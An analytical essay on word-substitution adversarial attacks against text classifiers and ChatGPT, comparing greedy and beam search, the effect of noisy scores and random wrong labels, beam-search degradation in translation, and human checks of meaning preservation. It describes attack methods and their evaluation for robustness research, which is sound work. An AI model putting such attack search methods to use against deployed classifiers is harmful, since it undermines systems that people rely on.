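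On the 20-word sentence, greedy search compares 95 new texts in its second round, and a beam of eight compares up to 760. If the texts are equally good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score is too high by about 0.12 in greedy search and 0.16 in beam search. In practice some texts are better than others. If the real differences have the same standard deviation as the errors, half of the top-scoring text's lead over the average is real. The top-scoring text of 95 then scores 0.18 above average and is 0.09 better than average, while the top-scoring text of 760 scores 0.22 above average and is 0.11 better. Testing more candidates still helps, but by less than the difference in scores.

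Random errors distort the results more when the program stops at the first wrong label. Suppose the model gives a wrong label on one query in 500 at random, regardless of the edit. A ranked search that makes its maximum of 120 queries has a 21% chance of getting at least one wrong label. A greedy search with 1,050 queries has an 88% chance, and a beam search with 7,700 queries is practically certain to get one. Beam search would then have the highest success rate even if none of the edits had any effect.

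The program can prevent this by sending an apparently successful text several more times before counting it as a success. It can also rescore the leading candidates in each round. Five more queries for each of the top 16 texts add 80 queries to a round of 760. These checks have to bypass any cache like TextAttack's, which would return the first answer again. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, repeating the query adds no information, but the wrong label is reproducible.

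Some score errors are consistent biases, which repeated queries don't remove. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared two ways of solving mathematics problems. One sampled complete solutions independently, and the other used a second model, the verifier, to score partial solutions and decide which to continue. The guided search did better at first but improved more slowly as the number of samples grew. In one comparison, independent sampling overtook it at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. A likely reason is that the verifier sometimes rejects a partial solution that would have turned out right.

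### Wide beams in machine translation

Machine translation is a well-known case where a wider beam can make the results worse. Beam search looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model. Wang and colleagues note that it consistently finds more probable sequences than greedy search, but these aren't always better translations. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested eight language pairs. In almost every case, quality peaked at some beam width, from four for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian, and then fell, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

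*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) went further and found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. This was possible because adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any unfinished translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. The table gives BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100.

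| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of ten | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Greedy and beam search produced usable translations only because they failed to find it. When Stahlberg and Byrne limited the exact search to translations as long as the reference, it scored 37.9 BLEU on about half of the test set, compared with 37.0 for a beam of ten. A thorough search was therefore harmless once the model's bias towards short translations could no longer affect the result. Similarly, *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered the BLEU score by more than 20 points, and that a reward for each additional word recovered most of the loss.

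Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, found a related pattern in three tasks, where wide beams favoured sequences that began with very improbable words and continued with more probable ones. *Understanding Beam Search Degradation in Neural Sequence Decoding*, a Fields Institute talk on the same work, reports that the loss of quality disappeared when the researchers prevented the search from choosing words much less probable than the most probable one.

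The analogy with adversarial text is only partial. A search for adversarial text checks whether the model's label has changed, whereas a translation program returns the text with the highest score and can't check whether it is a good translation. An overrated text that leaves the label unchanged therefore uses up queries but doesn't count as a failure. Word substitutions also barely change the length of a text, so they can't produce an equivalent of the empty translation.

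The analogy fits the constraints on meaning better, because an automatic similarity measure replaces human judgment and the program never checks whether the measure is right. A more thorough search is likely to find more texts on which the measure is wrong.

### When the changed label is right

The ABFS paper opens with a report that stock markets rose, "boosting investor optimism". After a few changes, including "boosting" to "dampening", ChatGPT changed its label from positive to negative. But news that dampens optimism is arguably negative, so the new label may be right. Xiao and colleagues concede that these kinds of changes conflict with the aim of preserving meaning, but still treat the new label as a mistake.

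Edits that reverse a sentence's sentiment score highly because they usually lower a competent model's confidence in the old label more than harmless synonyms do, so greedy and beam search both rank them near the top. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes an attack that changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic".

The ABS and BASFuzz papers don't ask people whether the meaning survived, relying instead on automatic measures, which Xiao and colleagues consider easier to verify and reproduce. To estimate false successes, they count grammatical errors, which averaged 5.9 per text for ABS and 12.5 for BASFuzz, the lowest in each comparison. But replacing "boosting" with "dampening" changes only one word and leaves the grammar intact, so neither the change rate nor the error count would reveal the change in meaning. ABS can also change the task itself. The only constraint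 Xiao and colleagues describe for it is a stop-word filter, which doesn't protect label names such as "negative" in the instructions.

Human checks of other word-substitution methods give mixed results. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people rated how well the changed texts preserved the original meaning on a scale from 1 to 4. The overall average was 2.11, and the averages for individual attacks ranged from 1.7 to 2.67. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that, for every attack it tested, people generally disagreed that the substitutes preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text.

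Poor lists of synonyms only partly explain why adversarial texts change meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people chose the substitutions themselves. They changed the classifier's label about half the time, using an average of 10.9 queries, but other people judged that only 58% of these texts kept their original sentiment. Selecting texts because the label changed will therefore also select some whose meaning changed.

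Other checks were more favourable. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, asked judges whether 100 altered film reviews were similar to the originals. Their average rating was 0.91, where 1 meant similar and 0.5 meant ambiguous. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people were only 2% less accurate at labelling altered IMDB reviews than the originals, and Lei and colleagues also found little difference.

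Some of the disagreement comes from the questions judges are asked. A long review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly positive. If people still give it the original label, a classifier that changes its label has made a real mistake. In translation or mathematics, a much smaller change can alter the correct output. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* recommends asking judges explicitly whether the changes preserve the meaning, rather than how similar the two texts are. It accepts a text only if the average answer is at least 4 ("agree") on a scale from 1 to 5.

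### Real failures or gaps in the constraints

Beam search could find more real failures than greedy search, more false ones, or both. In the first round, both methods test the same texts, so bad substitutes affect them equally. From the second round on, beam search tests more combinations of edits, including more in which two small changes in meaning add up to a large one. But it sometimes succeeds with fewer edits, which limits how much the meaning can change.

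In Fazla and colleagues' human check of beam search, only 7% of the sampled texts kept their meaning. The check didn't include greedy search, and no published study seems to have asked people to judge the results of both methods under the same constraints.

A small difference in quality could cancel out the beam's advantage. In the BeamAttack experiment, greedy search succeeded on 89.0% of the reviews and a beam of ten on 92.6%. If people confirmed 60% of the greedy successes as real failures, greedy search would have found real failures on 53.4% of all the reviews. The beam would have found no more than that if people confirmed only 57.7% of its successes. A check of 100 texts from each method couldn't reliably detect this 2.3-point difference, because each estimate would have a standard error of about 5 points.
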